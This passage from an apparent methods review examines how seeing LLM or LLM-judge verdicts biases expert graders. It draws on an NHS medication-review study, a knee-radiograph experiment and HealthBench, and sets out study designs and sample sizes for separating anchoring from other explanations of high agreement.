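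A different mix of patients seems more likely. The two numbers would balance if the system had initially flagged about 91% of the patients in the repeated runs. It flagged 79% of all 277 patients, but 92% of those outside the random group (167 of 182). The team's figures on variation in the system's scores also cover 190 patients, not 277. The repeated runs may have left out the random group, although the team describes them as covering the test set.

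If the rates are for the 182 patients outside the random group, the evidence for anchoring largely disappears. Self-agreement for those patients is 93.6%, which puts the ceiling between 93.6% and 96.7%. The clinician agreed with the system on 175 of the 182, or 96.2%, within that range.

These results could arise without anchoring. Suppose 158 of the 182 patients have a real problem, which the system always flags. The other 24 have no problem, but the system flags each of them 37.1% of the time. The clinician always gives the correct verdict, whether or not the system flags a problem.

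| | Example without anchoring | Study, outside the random group |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients flagged again | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Unflagged patients left unflagged again | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| False alarms | 9 | 7 |
| Missed problems | 0 | 0 |
| Clinician's agreement with the system | 95.1% | 96.2% |

The 62.9% matches because the example uses it as an input, and the group sizes were chosen to fit. Still, an unbiased clinician could have produced very similar results. The 62.9% would also be imprecise, because it would be based on repeated verdicts for only about 15 unflagged patients.

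*Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* tested whether runs were interchangeable by having models answer each of 54 cases three times. Scores did not differ significantly between rounds, but the models differed greatly in stability, so a ceiling calculated for one model can't be used for another. GPT-5.1's scores for the same case varied nearly twice as much as those of Gemini 3 Pro, the next least stable model.

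### Disagreement between clinicians

The ceiling describes an ideal grader, and a real clinician working blind would probably agree with the system less often. In *Precision of Medication Therapy Problem Identification and Classification*, primary care pharmacists reviewed the same 20 invented cases. They found the same number of medication problems only about half the time (ICC 0.45), but they agreed at least 73% of the time on whether a particular problem was present.

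Judgements of importance can differ even more. In *Introducing a pharmacist-led transmural care program to reduce drug-related problems*, a geriatrician and a pharmacist rated the clinical impact of 141 proposed changes to patients' treatment. The geriatrician thought 15 would have a major impact, and the pharmacist thought none would. Their weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.185.

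Anchoring could have added far more than 7.9 points if a blind clinician would have agreed with the NHS system much less than 89.3% of the time. The formula from the section on machine verdicts, agreement = a + (1 − a)m, gives the adoption rate a for any assumed level of blind agreement m.

| Blind agreement with the system | Adoption rate needed to reach 95.7% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 78% |
| 89.3% | 60% |
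| 94.3% | 24% |
| 95.7% | 0% |

The study has no blind verdicts, so any of these rates is possible.

Disagreement between clinicians also weakens the premise that each patient has one correct verdict. In *Pharmacist-led medication reviews for geriatric residents in German long-term care facilities*, pharmacists found only 84 of the 235 problems on a reference list. But the expert reviewers judged only four of the problems the pharmacists documented (3%) to be incorrect. The 66 others not on the list were of minor clinical relevance. Two medication reviews can therefore differ a lot without either containing many mistakes.

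Language models may be particularly inconsistent when several answers are defensible. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested models on four hospital decisions chosen to have no clear right answer. Individual models given the same case five times changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time.

Suppose the medication system always gives the same verdict on 80 of 100 patients and flags each of the other 20 in half of its runs. Two runs will agree on 90 patients on average. If either verdict is reasonable for all 20, a clinician could honestly accept whichever one she sees and agree with the system on all 100 patients. In the NHS study, about 35 such patients, or 13% of the sample, would account for the whole 6.4-point difference.

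Accepting either verdict is correct if the question is "Is this verdict acceptable?" It is a bias if the question is "Does this patient need an intervention?", because the system's output has changed the clinician's answer. The NHS study used one review for both purposes, so the clinician's assessment of the system's output also became the reference standard for whether the patient needed an intervention.

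The yes-or-no question may also have been easy to agree on for complex patients. Of 73 patients who had triggered an indicator, the clinician rejected the indicator's finding in 22, but found another clinical issue in 20 of those 22. When a patient takes many drugs, two reviewers can agree that something needs to change but have different problems in mind.

### Useful information in the output

Like the business school annotators, the clinician may have learned something from the system's reasons. These included dates, doses and test results, which could have drawn the clinician's attention to a drug interaction that was easy to miss in a long record.

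A model's output can help a clinician notice a problem, but it can also lead her to miss one. Suppose one run flags that a patient on methotrexate has no folic acid prescription, and another run does not. A clinician who sees the first run will probably agree that the patient needs an intervention, and be right. If she sees the second, she may overlook the missing prescription and wrongly agree that nothing needs to change. Both cases raise her agreement with the system above the level expected from blind grading, but she is wrong only in the second.

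The team's method can't separate anchoring on the system's verdict from being persuaded by its evidence, because it only counts how often verdicts match. A study could test this by giving some clinicians the evidence the system had found without its verdict. If they agreed with the system as often as clinicians who saw both, the evidence would be enough to explain the higher agreement.

### The unflagged patients

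When a model's verdicts change between runs but an expert agrees with nearly every verdict they review, that agreement still needs an explanation. The most important examples in the NHS study are the 59 patients whom the system did not flag. At the published rate, a new run would have flagged about 22 of them, yet the clinician agreed with the original verdict on all 59.

The team's explanation is that the system occasionally raises spurious concerns about patients who need no intervention. If so, the clinician was right all 59 times. But the evidence that these patients needed none comes from a clinician who had already seen the system find nothing that needed action.

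For at least 28 flagged patients, the clinician did notice issues that the system had missed, but for the 59 unflagged patients they found none that required an intervention. This could be automation bias, since a reviewer who sees no warning may search less carefully, as the readers in the mammography experiment did. It could also be that the unflagged patients were healthier, since 44 of the 59 came from the random group.

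The system's reported sensitivity of 100% depends on these patients. If 6 of the 59 had needed an intervention, sensitivity would have been 206 / 212, or 97%. If all 22 patients expected to gain a flag had needed an intervention, it would have been 206 / 228, or 90%.

The team could have made better use of the repeated runs, without needing a ceiling, by comparing the clinician's agreement with the reviewed run (95.7%) to the same clinician's agreement with the later runs. A clinician whose verdicts do not depend on the run she saw should agree equally often, on average, with that run and with new ones.

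This comparison can only be rough, because the published figures do not show how often later runs flagged the 12 patients whose flags the clinician had rejected. If the rates apply to all 277 patients, the clinician's verdicts would match a new run 85–91% of the time, which is 5 to 11 percentage points lower than for the reviewed run. If the rates apply only to the 182 patients outside the random group, the verdicts would match a new run 90–96% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the reviewed run, a difference of between zero and about 6 points.

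A clear difference would show that the clinician's verdicts depended on the run they saw, but the cause could be anchoring, useful evidence or a willingness to accept either verdict on borderline patients.

### Effects on the comparison of models

Any such dependence could also have affected the team's comparison of six model configurations. The team used gpt-oss-120b to turn the clinician's feedback into a list of correct issues and interventions for each patient, and an LLM judge scored every configuration against those lists. Since the clinician had reviewed the outputs of gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort, the lists may have favoured that configuration. For example, if the clinician accepted a minor issue they would not have raised themselves, any configuration that left it out would lose points.

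The medium setting scored highest, at 0.459, compared with 0.435 for high effort and 0.426 for low effort. The team suggests that longer reasoning can lead a model to overthink and abandon a correct answer. A reference standard based on the medium setting's outputs could also produce this ranking. The 0.024 gap between medium and high effort is only about one standard error, so it may be noise. The smaller models scored much lower, between 0.196 and 0.334, and bias in the reference standard alone is less likely to explain that difference.

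## Why disagreement does not reveal its cause

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) reported 95.7% agreement between the medication system and a clinician who had seen its verdicts. Anchoring could produce that figure, but so could several other causes, some of which involve no mistake by the clinician.

### Six explanations for the same grades

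Suppose an LLM judge passes or fails 100 contract summaries, and a lawyer who sees its verdicts agrees with 95 of them.

If she is anchored, she would have agreed with perhaps 80 of the judge's verdicts working blind. Seeing the verdicts leads her to agree on another 15 summaries, whether or not there are good reasons for them.

If the verdicts contain useful information, she might also have agreed with only 80 of them when working blind. She then reads the judge's reasons, notices clauses she had missed, and changes her mind about 15 summaries.

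If more than one answer is acceptable, the expert would have chosen differently on 15 borderline summaries, but she lets the judge's choices stand because she has no objection to them.

If she defers, she still thinks the judge is wrong about the 15 summaries but assumes that her firm wants her to follow it.

If she and the judge share training, they would have agreed on 95 summaries anyway. The judge may have learned from texts by lawyers who studied the same rules as she did, including any that are now out of date.

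Errors in the answer key change how a study scores an expert's agreement with the judge, but not how often she agrees. If the key repeats the judge's mistakes, the study will count her as right when she accepts them and wrong when she corrects them.

| Explanation | Agreement working blind | Agreement after seeing the verdicts | Her private view of the 15 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 80 | 95 | The judge is right |
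| Useful information | 80 | 95 | The judge is right, for a reason she has checked |
| More than one acceptable answer | 80 | 95 | Either verdict is fine |
| Deference | 80 | 95 | The judge is wrong |
| Shared training | 95 | 95 | She agreed from the start |

Confirm-or-correct review records only the 95. A blind measurement would distinguish shared training from the other four explanations, but those four would all predict the same two numbers. Several of the explanations could also be true at once.

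Knowing the correct answers helps less than one might expect, because an anchored lawyer can become more accurate without weighing the judge's reasons. Suppose that on the 20 summaries where she would have disagreed with the judge if she had worked blind, the judge was right on 12 and she was right on 8. If she adopts 15 of the judge's 20 verdicts regardless of merit, she will on average adopt 9 of the 12 correct verdicts and 6 of the 8 wrong ones. She will then be right on 11 of the 20, up from 8.

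If she does weigh them, she might adopt all 12 correct verdicts and only 3 of the wrong ones, and so be right about 17. Her agreement with the judge is 95 in both cases. A researcher needs her blind grades and a trustworthy answer key to see that here she accepts correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones.

### What agreement figures leave open

The adoption rates calculated earlier for the NHS clinician ran from 0% to 78%, depending on how often the clinician, working blind, would have agreed with the system. If blind agreement was 90%, the adoption rate was 57%, and following the system accounts for about 16 of the 265 agreements. If blind agreement was 80%, following the system accounts for about 43. The study measured only the overall agreement rate, which is not enough to calculate both the blind agreement rate and the adoption rate.

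Adding a second grader who sees the same machine verdicts does not solve the problem. Suppose two graders each agree with the machine on 90% of yes-or-no items and with each other on 82%. Every row of the next table would produce exactly those figures, as long as the items on which one grader adopts the verdict, or independently disagrees with it, are unrelated to the items on which the other does.

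| Adoption rate | Blind agreement with the machine | Blind agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 82% |
| 50% | 80% | 68% |
| 75% | 60% | 52% |

In the last row, graders working blind would agree barely more than half the time, yet the study would report 82% agreement. Adding more graders of the same kind would make the 90% and 82% figures more precise, but readers still could not tell which row was true.

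### Hidden tolerance

Tolerance of more than one answer is particularly hard to detect because most grading forms accept only one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three sources of variation in such grades. Graders may differ about which answers are acceptable, they may make careless errors, and they may have to choose between answers that they find equally reasonable. In matrix form, their model is

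O = F E θ

Here θ is the share of graders who hold each view ("only yes", "only no" or "either"), E describes their errors, and F describes how they choose when they would accept either answer. The researcher sees only O, the share of graders who give each answer.

Suppose 60 of 100 physicians mark a chatbot's answer as safe and 40 mark it as unsafe. The two groups may firmly disagree. Or all 100 might accept either label, and 60 happened to choose "safe". In principle, it could also be that all 100 would consider the answer safe on a careful reading, and 40 made a mistake. An LLM judge that labels the answer unsafe contradicts 60 physicians in the first case, none in the second and all 100 in the third.

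Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if graders make no careless errors, forced choices can't reveal their views unless the form has a separate option for each view, such as "either".

These hidden views can determine which judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues compared five LLM judges with people's ratings of online comments. The ratings did not distinguish "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers had to assume how many people who gave that combined answer would also have accepted "toxic". If they assumed none would, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge, matching the human decision to allow or block a comment 61% of the time. If they assumed 40% would, it matched only 42%, while Mistral Small's figure rose from 6% to 100%. Mistral Small would show this pattern if it called almost every comment toxic. The models are old, but a newer judge would face the same problem because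 the information is missing from the human ratings.

### Physicians and the values behind clinical decisions

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that fits at least two of these explanations. The researchers built a benchmark of 50 clinical dilemmas, such as whether to detain a psychiatric patient or let them go home. Each dilemma has two possible decisions. The benchmark tags each decision as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of four values: the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. That makes eight tags per dilemma and 400 in total.

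Eight physicians later retagged the dilemmas, with two or three assigned to each, without seeing the original tags or one another's. On average, two physicians agreed with each other on 59% of the tags, but they agreed with the original tags 70% of the time.

The original tags may have contained less noise. GPT-5.2 proposed them, one physician edited or approved them, and a second physician then approved them. Physicians rejected 60 of the 110 dilemmas they reviewed and changed the tags in 18 of the 50 they kept. If this process removed unusual tags, the remaining tags would be easier to match than a single physician's.

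*What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, gives an example of this effect. Its two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other on one criterion. But two LLM judges each had a kappa of at least 0.63 with the experts' average, which is less noisy than either expert's scores alone.

If each tag has only two plausible labels and all tags are equally contestable, the ceiling formula shows that 59% agreement between physicians allows at most 71% agreement with a noise-free tag. The observed 70% is just below this limit. The limit would fall to 68% if one tag in ten were beyond dispute and the rest were equally contestable. It would rise to 75% if all tags were equally contestable but each had three plausible labels, with the two less popular ones equally common. However, 83% of the disagreements were between "neutral" and another label, so most tags probably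 had only two plausible labels. Noise reduction can therefore explain the 70%, but probably only if the original tags nearly always matched the majority view.

The physicians' history with the benchmark offers another explanation, since all eight had helped to build or approve it. Some may have remembered tags, or learned during the work when to call a decision "neutral". Suppose the original tags were no better than another physician's. Each physician reproduces the original tag from memory or habit on a share *a* of items, and otherwise agrees with the tags and with colleagues at the same rate, x. The observed figures then require

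a + (1 − a)x = 0.70

a² + (1 − a²)x = 0.59

The solution is a = 0.37 and x = 0.53. This explanation reproduces both figures without any reduction in noise. It may require too much memory to be the full explanation, particularly for dilemmas a physician had not worked on before. But shared habits could have the same effect as memory, and a mixture of the two explanations would also fit.

Anchoring may also have affected the original tags. The first physician saw GPT-5.2's proposed tags before deciding whether to change them, and left those for 32 of the 50 dilemmas unchanged. Hiding the tags from the later physicians did not remove any influence GPT-5.2 had on the original ones.

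The choice of tags affects the benchmark's results. When Chandak and colleagues replaced the original tags with the new ones, 6 of the 12 language models appeared to rank a different value highest. The order of the models by their distance from a separate panel of physicians changed less.

### The knee radiograph experiment

Over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict, so researchers can't measure it without knowing which verdicts are wrong. Suppose an AI misjudges 20 of 100 images and a grader accepts all its verdicts, making her over-reliance rate 20%. If the answer key contains 10 errors and they all match the AI's, the measured rate is 10%. If all 10 are instead on images the AI judged correctly, the measured rate is 30%.

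Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the answer key matters. They had 51 Hungarian high school students without medical training look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee radiographs. Each student examined the images twice, 28 days apart, once with AI help and once without, in random order. In the AI session, students recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. This gave the experiment the blind measurement that the NHS study lacked.

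The answer key came from a public collection, which labelled 25 images healthy and 25 as showing osteoarthritis. The AI matched these labels on only 35 images, because the researchers wanted the students to encounter bad advice. A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers, and resolved disagreements in a meeting. They used a standard scale on which 0 is healthy, 1 is doubtful and 2 to 4 indicate osteoarthritis. The panel graded 23 of the 50 images as doubtful and moved another five from healthy to osteoarthritis.

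The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% according to the public labels, and from 78.4% to 80.8% according to the panel's grades with the doubtful images left out. In the next table, an odds ratio above 1 means the students did better with the AI.

| Answer key | Images | Odds ratio | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 |
| Panel, doubtful images left out | 27 | 1.16 | 0.178 |
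| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as osteoarthritis | 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 |
| Public labels, without the panel's doubtful images | 27 | 1.14 | 0.087 |
| Public labels, the panel's doubtful images only | 23 | 1.37 | <0.001 |

The non-significant result on 27 images is weak evidence that the AI did not help. A test on fewer images is less sensitive, and the 95% interval, from 0.93 to 1.45, includes the 1.23 from the full set. The public labels also gave a non-significant result on the same 27 images, so dropping images, rather than relabelling them, caused much of the change. Counting the doubtful images as either healthy or osteoarthritis keeps all 50 and is a better test of the labels. The benefit shrank both times, but each version assigns a label to images for which the panel had none.

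Most of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images. The students changed 243 answers after seeing the AI's, including 142 on those images. By the public labels, 116 of the 142 changes were improvements, but the panel's grades cannot confirm any of them. The other 101 changes were on the remaining 27 images. By the public labels, 68 of these were improvements and 33 were mistakes. By the panel's grades, 61 were improvements and 40 were mistakes.

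Measured over-reliance changed even more. The last two rates in the next table come from the published counts.

| Answer key | Over-reliance, share of all answers | AI errors that the students accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Public labels | 15.6% | False alarms and missed disease |
| Panel, doubtful images left out | 7.8% | Missed disease only |
| Panel, doubtful images counted as healthy | 13.9% | 70% false alarms |
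| Panel, doubtful images counted as osteoarthritis | 20.9% | Missed disease only |

A researcher could conclude from the same answers either that the students mainly accepted false alarms or that they accepted none. This is partly because the AI gave no false alarms on the 27 clear images, so the students had none to accept.

These rates also overstate the AI's influence, because a student who agreed with a wrong AI answer counted as over-reliant even if she had already given that answer herself. By the public labels, students agreed with a wrong AI answer about 398 times, but they abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's only 59 times. In at least 339 cases, the student had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. The images may have been difficult for both the student and the AI, or the public labels may have been wrong.

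The AI was trained on labels from the same public collection, so it might have repeated their mistakes. Baltay and colleagues found no sign of this among the 50 images. The AI agreed with the public label on 61% of the images where the panel disagreed with that label, and on 82% of the images where the panel agreed with it. But Baltay and colleagues chose the images to include a fixed number of each kind of AI error, so this sample can't show how often the AI and the labels share mistakes in general.

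The panel is not clearly a better authority than the public labels, either. Before they met, its members had a kappa of only 0.18 on the five-grade scale and 0.38 on the yes-or-no question. They also gave higher grades on average than the public collection, which may reflect a difference in severity rather than errors in the public labels. Baltay and colleagues therefore conclude that their results were unstable across two expert standards, not that the panel had corrected the first.

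### When low agreement is not bias

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and blame bias for disagreement that comes from an ambiguous task. The knee panel's kappa of 0.18, for example, may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than careless or biased readers. Their grades were within one step of each other 84% of the time, and the early signs of osteoarthritis are hard to tell apart on a radiograph.

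HealthBench has the same problem with text. Its physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. Someone who saw only the disagreement might try to find and remove biased physicians, even though the conversations also contributed to it.

It is also hard to predict which cases will divide physicians. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, a model using features such as response length and criterion wording could identify which of two cases was disputed only 58% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A model using a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing.

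No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so the study can't separate a physician's settled view of a case from a passing lapse. It cites an experiment in which pathologists who reread biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. From this, the study suggests that passing noise might account for 20–40% of the variation left unexplained by differences between physicians and between criteria.

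The three psychiatrists studied by Jafari and colleagues disagreed in a way that looks even more like bias. One criterion was how clearly a chatbot's response acknowledged its limits. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 responses 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4. From these figures alone, Rater C would seem to be simply a harsh grader.

In interviews, however, the two psychiatrists described different standards. Rater C gave high scores only when the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Both are reasonable readings of the criterion, and a 90-minute calibration session had not settled which one to use.

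The interviews don't rule out severity, because they took place after the grading and a strict grader can usually find a principle to justify her scores. Scores on the other criteria could help, but the paper is inconsistent about the scale for potential harm. It describes 5 as the best score on every criterion, yet elsewhere explains that higher harm scores mean more harm. Rater C gave the highest harm scores of the three. If a 5 meant little harm, Rater C was lenient on that criterion, which would count against general severity. If it meant serious harm, Rater C was strict throughout.

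Retraining Rater C to use Rater A's standard would raise agreement whether Rater C was too severe or both standards were defensible. The scores would become more accurate only in the first case. In the second, the data would no longer reflect one of the defensible standards.

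## Study designs that separate one bias from another

Researchers can't tell from an agreement rate alone what produced it, but they can rule out some explanations by controlling what each expert sees and when. The table lists seven ways to do this.

| Design | Left to chance | Effect isolated | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind or shown grading | Whether the expert sees the verdict | Total effect of seeing it | Enough grades for two groups |
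| Right and wrong verdicts, shown or hidden | Whether the expert sees the verdict, and sometimes whether it is right | Gains from right verdicts and losses from wrong ones | Grades for four groups, plus a reliable answer key |
| Blind grade, then disclosure | Nothing | Change in an expert's grade after disclosure | A short second look |
| Several runs of one model | Which run each expert sees | Dependence on the run | At least two experts per case |
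| Counterbalanced order | Which order each expert gets | Effect of position | None |
| Hidden repeats | Which outputs return | An expert's own inconsistency | One full grade per repeat |
| All graders see all outputs | Nothing | Differences in severity | One full set of grades per expert |

### Blind or shown grading

In the simplest experiment, all experts grade the same outputs but are randomly assigned to see the LLM judge's verdicts or not. The blind group shows how often the other experts would have agreed with the judge without seeing its verdicts, a figure the NHS study lacks. Comparing the two groups can rule out shared training as the reason for high agreement, but it can't separate anchoring from useful information, tolerance or deference, as the previous section showed.

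Kapetanovic and colleagues could not separate anchoring from deference, because their LLM judges did not know that the prior scores were random. Telling some graders that the score is random would help separate the two, because those graders would have no reason to defer to it.

Schroeder and colleagues, who used this design with crowdworkers, suggest testing domain experts next.

### Right and wrong verdicts

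Seeing an LLM judge's verdict can help an expert or mislead her, and a two-by-two design measures both effects. In this example, which uses invented numbers, lawyers pass or fail contract summaries for which the researchers know the correct grade. An LLM judge has graded the same summaries, and the researchers randomize whether a lawyer sees its verdict on each one. The table shows the share of the lawyers' grades that are correct.

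| | Verdict hidden | Verdict shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict right | 85% | 95% | +10 points |
| Judge's verdict wrong | 65% | 45% | −20 points |

Seeing a right verdict raises the lawyers' accuracy by 10 points, and seeing a wrong one lowers it by 20. The other 20 points of the gap between 95% and 45% exist even when nobody sees the verdicts, because the judge tends to fail on summaries that lawyers also find difficult. Without the hidden column, a researcher would see only the full 50-point gap.

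If the judge is right on 80% of summaries, showing its verdicts raises the lawyers' overall accuracy from 81% to 85%. Their agreement with the judge rises much more, from 75% to 87%. Of those 12 points, 8 come from lawyers avoiding their own mistakes and 4 from lawyers adopting the judge's mistakes. A study that measured only agreement could not separate these two effects.

The table also suggests that the lawyers followed right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. Wrong verdicts lost them 20 of the 65 points they would have earned working blind, or 31%. If they had followed right verdicts just as readily, they would have fixed 31% of their own mistakes and gained 4.6 points, but they gained 10. The judge's reasons may have persuaded them. They may also have felt less sure of the grades they had got wrong, in which case even a verdict without reasons would have swayed them more easily.

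Researchers can instead set the verdicts themselves, giving some lawyers a right verdict and others a wrong one for the same summary. Difficulty then can't explain any difference between the rows. But invented mistakes may be easier to spot than a judge's real ones, and lawyers who notice that half the verdicts are wrong may stop trusting any of them. Both versions need a reliable answer key, since errors in the key put some verdicts in the wrong row.

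Experiments with wrong advice can also record what people would do next. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) describes a trial in which 105 medical residents interpreted an electrocardiogram (ECG) and chose how to manage the patient. Such a trial can show whether a misreading would have changed the treatment.

*Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-suggested labels, separately counts undercorrection (leaving a wrong label in place) and overcorrection (changing a right one). When annotators had to supply a correction for every label they marked as wrong, undercorrection rose and overcorrection fell, so the extra work seems to have discouraged both justified and unjustified changes. Annotators with more negative attitudes to AI overcorrected more but were more accurate overall, because they left fewer wrong labels in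 place. However, more than half of the annotators had not answered the survey on attitudes.

### A blind grade followed by disclosure

An expert can record her own grade before seeing an LLM judge's verdict and a second grade afterward, which takes little more work than grading once. The verdict can't have influenced the first grade, so researchers can use that grade to check the judge. The change between the two grades shows how she responded to the verdict. Her severity affects both grades equally, so it doesn't affect the change.

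*AbGen* (2025) uses a similar sequence, but with a reference answer instead of a verdict. In this benchmark, language models design ablation studies, which are experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each part contributes. Experts score a design for importance, faithfulness and soundness, then see a reference design and adjust their scores if they had overlooked something. If they saw the reference first, they might penalise a reasonable design for differing from it. The annotators in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* also graded blind before they saw the automated scores.

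However, the expert's own first grade may also anchor her. The reviewer anchoring trial found no evidence of this but was too small to rule it out. Suppose that experts who grade a legal memo blind give it 5 out of 10 on average, while experts who see the judge's 8 from the start give it 7. A third group grades blind, also averaging 5, then sees the 8 and moves to 5.8. The gap between 5.8 and 7 could mean that the judge's score anchored the second group or that the third group's first grades anchored them. Researchers can't tell which from this design unless they know how far the 8 should have moved the experts.

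### Several runs of the same model

Researchers can also use a model's inconsistency instead of inventing mistakes. They run the model several times on each case and randomly choose which run each expert sees. Suppose a medication system flags some patients in one run but not in another. If 70% of clinicians who see a flag recommend an intervention, compared with 45% of those who see no flag for the same patients, the choice of run has changed the recommendation rate by 25 percentage points.

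All the outputs are genuine. Researchers can detect the effect without an answer key, although they would need one to tell whether the effect did harm. But as in the NHS study, the cause could be anchoring, persuasive evidence or a willingness to accept either recommendation.

The design takes a lot of expert time if the system is fairly stable. The NHS system's self-agreement is about 89%, so two runs would give different verdicts on only about 11 of every 100 patients. Researchers can run the system in advance and give experts only the cases on which its verdict changes. This replaces expert time with computing time, but the result then applies only to unstable cases.

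### Order, repeats and shared outputs

Counterbalancing means giving different graders different orders so that each system appears equally often in each position. With five systems, five of the 120 possible orders are enough to put every system in every position once, and ten are enough if each system must also follow every other system equally often. *ToST* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, used a counterbalanced design in which ten students each had a session with all five systems. Counterbalancing stops position from favouring one system, but it doesn't show whether contrast, fatigue or something else caused a position effect.

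Having each person judge every system takes time, although counterbalancing itself adds none. In a separate part of *ToST*, seven experts each rated 100 anonymised tutoring sessions, 20 from each system. At ten minutes per session, that would be almost 17 hours per expert.

With hidden repeats, an expert grades some outputs twice without knowing it. Any change in her grades reflects her own inconsistency rather than a difference between graders. But if she remembers her earlier grades and repeats them, she will seem more consistent than she is. Suppose she would repeat a yes-or-no grade 80% of the time if she judged each output afresh, but she remembers a quarter of her grades and repeats them. Her measured self-consistency would be 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 85%. Researchers can leave a longer gap between the two gradings. They can also ask her afterwards which outputs she recognised and analyse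 those separately.

A study that aims to measure noise should repeat the original task unchanged. *Impact of automatic acquisition of key clinical information* describes an experiment in which three cardiologists interpreted 52 ECGs without clinical information, then again three weeks later with the patients' histories. A changed interpretation could be due to the history or to ordinary inconsistency. Showing the cardiologists a random half of the ECGs without histories the second time would have helped to separate the two.

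If every grader sees every output, differences in how harshly they grade cancel out when systems are compared. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), a study of AI-written literature surveys, three evaluators each assessed all 81 outputs, which took three times as much grading as assigning each output to one evaluator. This design can't reveal a bias that all the graders share. It also can't separate a grader's consistent reaction to a particular output from random variation unless graders score some outputs twice without being told.

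### How many grades a study needs

Suppose researchers want to know whether seeing a verdict raises agreement from 90% to 95%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, the number of grades per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 0.95 and 0.90, this gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 grades per group.

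The formula assumes that the grades are independent, but grades from the same expert tend to be alike. If each expert grades m items and the intraclass correlation is ρ, the required number of grades increases by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 items per expert and a correlation of 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 840 grades from 42 experts. At ten minutes per grade, the whole study would take about 280 hours of expert time.

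The study would take about half as long if each expert graded ten items blind and ten with the judge's verdict. Comparing each expert's two sets of grades cancels out her general tendency to agree with the judge, so about 410 grades per condition, from 41 experts, would be enough. This assumes that the verdicts affect all experts equally. An expert might also learn the judge's habits from the verdicts she sees and apply them to the items she grades blind.

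Detecting a larger effect takes far fewer grades. For a rise from 80% to 95%, about 70 independent grades per group could be enough. The NHS team could have tested for anchoring without adding any patients by hiding the system's verdict for a random half of its 277 patients. The test would have had about an 80% chance of detecting anchoring if the clinician's blind agreement was 86%, and a better chance if it was lower. The result would have applied only to that one clinician.

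Analyzing right and wrong verdicts separately can also save time. In the invented two-by-two example, detecting the 4-point rise in overall accuracy would take about 1,380 independent grades per group. Detecting the 10-point gain on right verdicts and the 20-point loss on wrong ones separately would take about 137 and 93 grades per cell, or 460 in total. Fewer grades are needed because the two effects partly cancel out in the overall figure. The time saved depends on having enough wrong verdicts, which are rare if the judge is good.

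Another way to save expert time is to have an LLM judge grade every output and experts grade a random sample. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposed protocol for evaluating AI in companies, identifies expert time as the limiting factor and recommends this approach, known as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is the judge's average grade over all outputs plus the average difference (expert grade minus judge grade) on the sample.

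This correction works only if the experts grade blind, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge passes 80% of outputs and blind experts pass 70%. The correction subtracts 10 points to reach 70%. If the experts instead see the judge's verdicts and adopt half of them, they will pass 75%, and the correction will remove only half of the judge's error.

The estimate can also be imprecise. In *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026), all the experts labelled answers from both conditions, but only for 22 of 179 questions. By their labels, coverage on those 22 was 24.9 points higher in one condition. The corrected estimate for all 179 questions was 15.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to 33.0.

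### How current evaluations hide verdicts

Many evaluations now hide automated scores from the experts who check them. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested AI health assistants in conversations with simulated patients and had a panel of two language models score the results. Eight licensed clinicians then scored 75 of the conversations. To prevent anchoring, the review screen hid the panel's scores and the names of the assistants' models. The panel's scores were within one point of the clinicians' average on a 5-point scale in 79–93% of cases, depending on the criterion.

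The clinicians may still have learned the panel's standards before they graded. They completed three practice rounds on other conversations, and after each round the researchers analysed where the clinicians disagreed with one another and with the panel. The clinicians scored too generously at first and then overcorrected, so the researchers gave them guides and examples. Only two major disagreements remained by the last practice round. If the guides moved the clinicians towards the panel's standards, hiding the panel's scores later would not have undone that. Researchers could test for this by calibrating a random half of the clinicians only against one another.

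*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) used blind grading to choose between two sets of labels for MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical score calculations. GPT-4 had helped derive the original labels, and a newer model recalculated the answers. Three physicians then worked through 50 items on which the old and new labels differed greatly, without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with the new labels 74% of the time and with the old ones 20%.

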